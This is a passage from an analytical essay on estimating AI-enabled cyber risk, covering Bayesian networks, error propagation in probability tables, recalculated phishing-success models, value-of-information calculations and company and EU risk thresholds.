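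The results in the table show why that conversion is difficult. The network needs an estimate of how often employees fall for well-written messages that get past a good filter. The click experiment and the detection test each measured one part of this, and multiplying their results would assume that the messages most likely to get past a filter are no better than average at fooling people. The count of attacks is even harder to use, because it starts more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and includes growth unrelated to AI.

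Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation typically needs established historical data. But Righetti's bioterrorism model runs a simulation mostly on expert judgement, and a Bayesian network without data also needs expert judgement for its probability tables. A more distinctive advantage of Bayesian networks is that they can update every node when evidence arrives about one.

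### How evidence moves through a network

An invented example with four nodes shows how this works. An AI system writes phishing emails either at an expert's level or crudely, with a 50% chance of each. The target company has a weak filter with a probability of 40% and a strong one with a probability of 60%. These two nodes determine the chance that an employee clicks:

| AI's writing | Filter | Chance of a click |
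|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 50% |
| Expert | Strong | 10% |
| Crude | Weak | 10% |
| Crude | Strong | 1% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives

P(click) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 15.3%

The fourth node is a writing test, which an expert-level system passes 90% of the time and a crude one 30% of the time. Suppose the system passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(expert | pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 75%

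The first two rows of the table now get more weight, and the chance of a click rises to 20.7%.

Observing an effect also changes the probabilities of its causes. If there is no test result but an employee has clicked, the probability that the AI writes at an expert's level rises from 50% to 85%, and the probability that the filter is weak rises from 40% to 78%. Inspecting the filter then changes the estimate of the AI's writing ability. Finding a strong filter raises the probability of expert writing to 91%, because crude emails would rarely have got through. Finding a weak one lowers it to 83%. Before the click, inspecting the filter would not have changed that estimate.

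### How an error in a table spreads

An error in one row affects the result in proportion to the probability that the row applies. Suppose the table gives a 50% chance of a click for expert writing and a weak filter, but the figure should be 25%. This row applies in 20% of cases, so the error adds 5 percentage points to the estimated overall chance of a click. Once the system has passed the writing test, the row applies in 30% of cases and the same error adds 7.5 points. If the company is known to have a strong filter, the row doesn't apply and the error adds nothing.

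The backward reasoning goes wrong too. With the corrected row, a click should raise the probability of expert writing to 78% instead of 85%.

Errors in the table for the test are easier to miss. Suppose the test is so easy that crude systems pass it 80% of the time, not the 30% entered in the table. Before a test result is entered, the chance of a click is 15.3% either way, so a sensitivity analysis would give the entry a share of zero. But after a pass, the network gives a 20.7% chance of a click, when the correct probability is 15.9%. Analysts should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis with each test result they might plausibly enter.

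A missing arrow can distort the estimate as much as a wrong number. If the system passes a second test with the same pass rates, and the network treats the two tests as independent, the probability of expert writing rises from 75% to 90%, but it should stay at 75% if the second test is practically a copy of the first. AI companies risk this error because they often run several benchmarks on closely related skills.

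Every arrow into a node multiplies the number of rows in its table. Jackson and colleagues give one node, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, four possible states. If it depended on three other nodes with four states each, its table would have 64 rows and need 192 independent probabilities. They expect filling in the nodes to be the most labour-intensive part.

The Berkeley researchers suggest seven kinds of validity test for a finished network, including whether it would have predicted real incidents. One incident that could be used is a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations. But people who build a network after reading about an incident will probably make sure the network fits it, so only incidents that happen after the network is built would be a proper test.

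### A phishing model with numbers

An earlier paper by Lohn and Jackson, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), does calculate a result. An attacker sends *n* messages and succeeds if at least one person clicks before anyone or anything raises the alarm. If *c* is the chance of a click per message, *h* the chance that a person reports it and *m* the chance that a filter flags it, then

P(undetected success) = [1 − (1 − c)ⁿ] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]ⁿ

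For an AI that writes as well as a human expert, the paper assumes a click rate of 30% and a reporting rate of 0.5%, and finds an 84% chance of success with nine messages. That figure implies that filters flag about 1% of messages. The paper also considers a better filter that flags 25%, which its authors thought might be optimistic. The first row below is the published result, and the others are recalculations:

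| Click rate | Messages flagged | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| 54% | 1% | 5 | 91% |
| 30% | 25% | 2 | 28% |
| 54% | 25% | 2 | 44% |
| 30% | 25%, same verdict on every copy | 12 | 70% |

The 54% comes from the later experiment, so the assumed click rate was probably much too low. This error hardly matters when filters are weak, because an attacker who sends enough messages will almost certainly get a click anyway, but with better filters it changes the result by more than half.

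The last row drops the formula's assumption that the filter classifies each message independently. Under that assumption, an attacker who sends many messages will soon trigger an alarm. But if the messages are nearly identical, the filter may well classify them all the same way. The attacker then faces a single 25% risk of an alarm while sending as many messages as before. This change to the structure raises the attacker's chance of success from 28% to 70%. A Bayesian network can represent it with one extra node for whether the filter recognises the campaign.

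### When an error matters for a decision

These errors matter in practice only if they change the decision. The earlier fraud example has four independent factors and a median cost of $950,000 a year. Suppose a government will act only if the median rises above $9.5 million, ten times its present value.

Learning a factor exactly multiplies the median cost by the ratio of the factor's true value to its old median. Any single factor would therefore have to be at least ten times its median to trigger action. For a factor with log standard deviation σ, the probability of this is

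P(action) = P(Z > ln(10) / σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. For the amount stolen, σ is 1.40 and ln(10) / σ is 1.645, so the probability is 5%. For the chance of success the probability is 0.05%, and for each of the two narrow factors it is about one in 43 million.

The amount stolen accounts for about four times as much of the uncertainty as the chance of success does, but an error in the amount stolen is a hundred times more likely to change the decision. This gap depends on how far away the threshold is. If the government acted when the median doubled, the probability of changing the decision would be 31% for the amount stolen, 16% for the chance of success and 5% for each narrow factor.

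These probabilities leave out what a better decision would be worth. The value of information is the expected benefit of deciding after learning something, minus the expected benefit of deciding now:

VOI = E[max over a of E(benefit of a | x)] − max over a of E(benefit of a)

where *a* is the action and *x* is what the study reveals. Suppose a safeguard would halve the cost of the fraud but costs $5 million a year. The expected cost of the fraud is $3.9 million a year, so the safeguard would save only $1.9 million, and the government should not buy it. It would be worth buying if the expected cost turned out to be more than $10 million.

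| What the government learns | Uncertainty share | Median exceeds $9.5 million | Safeguard becomes worth buying | Value of the information, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount stolen | 70% | 5% | 8% | $560,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 17% | 0.05% | 4% | $83,000 |
| Attempts per year | 6% | almost never | 0.7% | $5,000 |
| Total cost per dollar stolen | 6% | almost never | 0.7% | $5,000 |
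| All four | 100% | 8% | 8% | $770,000 |

A $200,000 study that determined the average amount stolen would pay for itself within a year. A study of the number of attempts at the same price would take about 40 years, by which time the answer would be useless. These values are upper limits because real studies are imperfect. A study that removed only half of the log variance for the amount stolen would be worth about $250,000 a year and would push the median above $9.5 million only 1% of the time. Waiting for the results would also lose money if the fraud continued in the meantime.

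The low values for the narrow factors depend heavily on whether their ranges are honest. Widening the interval for the number of attempts from a ratio of 4 to a ratio of 16 raises its uncertainty share only to 21%, but it raises the chance that learning the number would push the median over $9.5 million from one in 43 million to about one in 300. An analyst should therefore be slow to conclude that a stage could never change a decision.

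### What companies and the EU require

Few company thresholds contain the numbers such a calculation needs. Those that Jackson and colleagues found, in frameworks from 2023 to 2025, mostly concern capability:

- Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.
- Meta's includes the automated discovery of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.
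- OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but a later version dropped this.
- xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities. xAI's definition, for example, specifies a level of harm, but a company would also need to decide what yearly chance of that harm it would accept. Companies revise these frameworks often (Google's was already on its third version), so the current wording may differ.

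The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, requires more of companies that sign it. Companies can use it voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must estimate both the probability and the severity of each serious risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution or just as a label such as "moderate".

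Companies must also define measurable risk tiers, and may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The tiers must be based on capabilities and can also include risk estimates. A company could therefore estimate a risk, as the code requires, and still base its decision mainly on a test score. Each company also proposes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which regulators compare the results of a company's risk model with limits set in advance.

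The code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin, which must allow for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguards that attackers might get around, and weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Historical accuracy is unusually hard to account for because AI risk estimates have so little history. One of the few examples is the forecast for Active Site's trial, in which the median forecast for people with LLMs was five times too high.

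The companies' reports to the EU's AI Office must explain the margin, describe uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and list foreseeable conditions under which the risk would stop being acceptable. Companies must also give the assumptions and uncertainties behind any prediction of when they will reach the next risk tier. The measures on estimating and accepting risk do not set a size for the margin, require a 90% interval, or require a breakdown of the uncertainty by stage.

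A margin that depends on uncertainty can greatly change which stages are worth studying. Suppose the yearly cost of the fraud is acceptable only if there is at least a 95% chance that it is below $10 million. The median then has to be below the limit by a factor of about 16, or at most $640,000, so the present median of $950,000 is too high. If researchers learned that the average amount stolen was exactly $10,000, the median would stay the same, but the required margin would shrink to a factor of about 4.5 and the risk would become acceptable.

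Under this rule, learning the amount stolen would make the risk acceptable 73% of the time, learning the chance of success 42% of the time, and learning the number of attempts 23% of the time. Under the rule that required a tenfold rise in the median, learning the number of attempts would almost never have changed the decision. The four ranges are the same under both rules, so a company cannot tell which errors matter most until it has chosen its rule.
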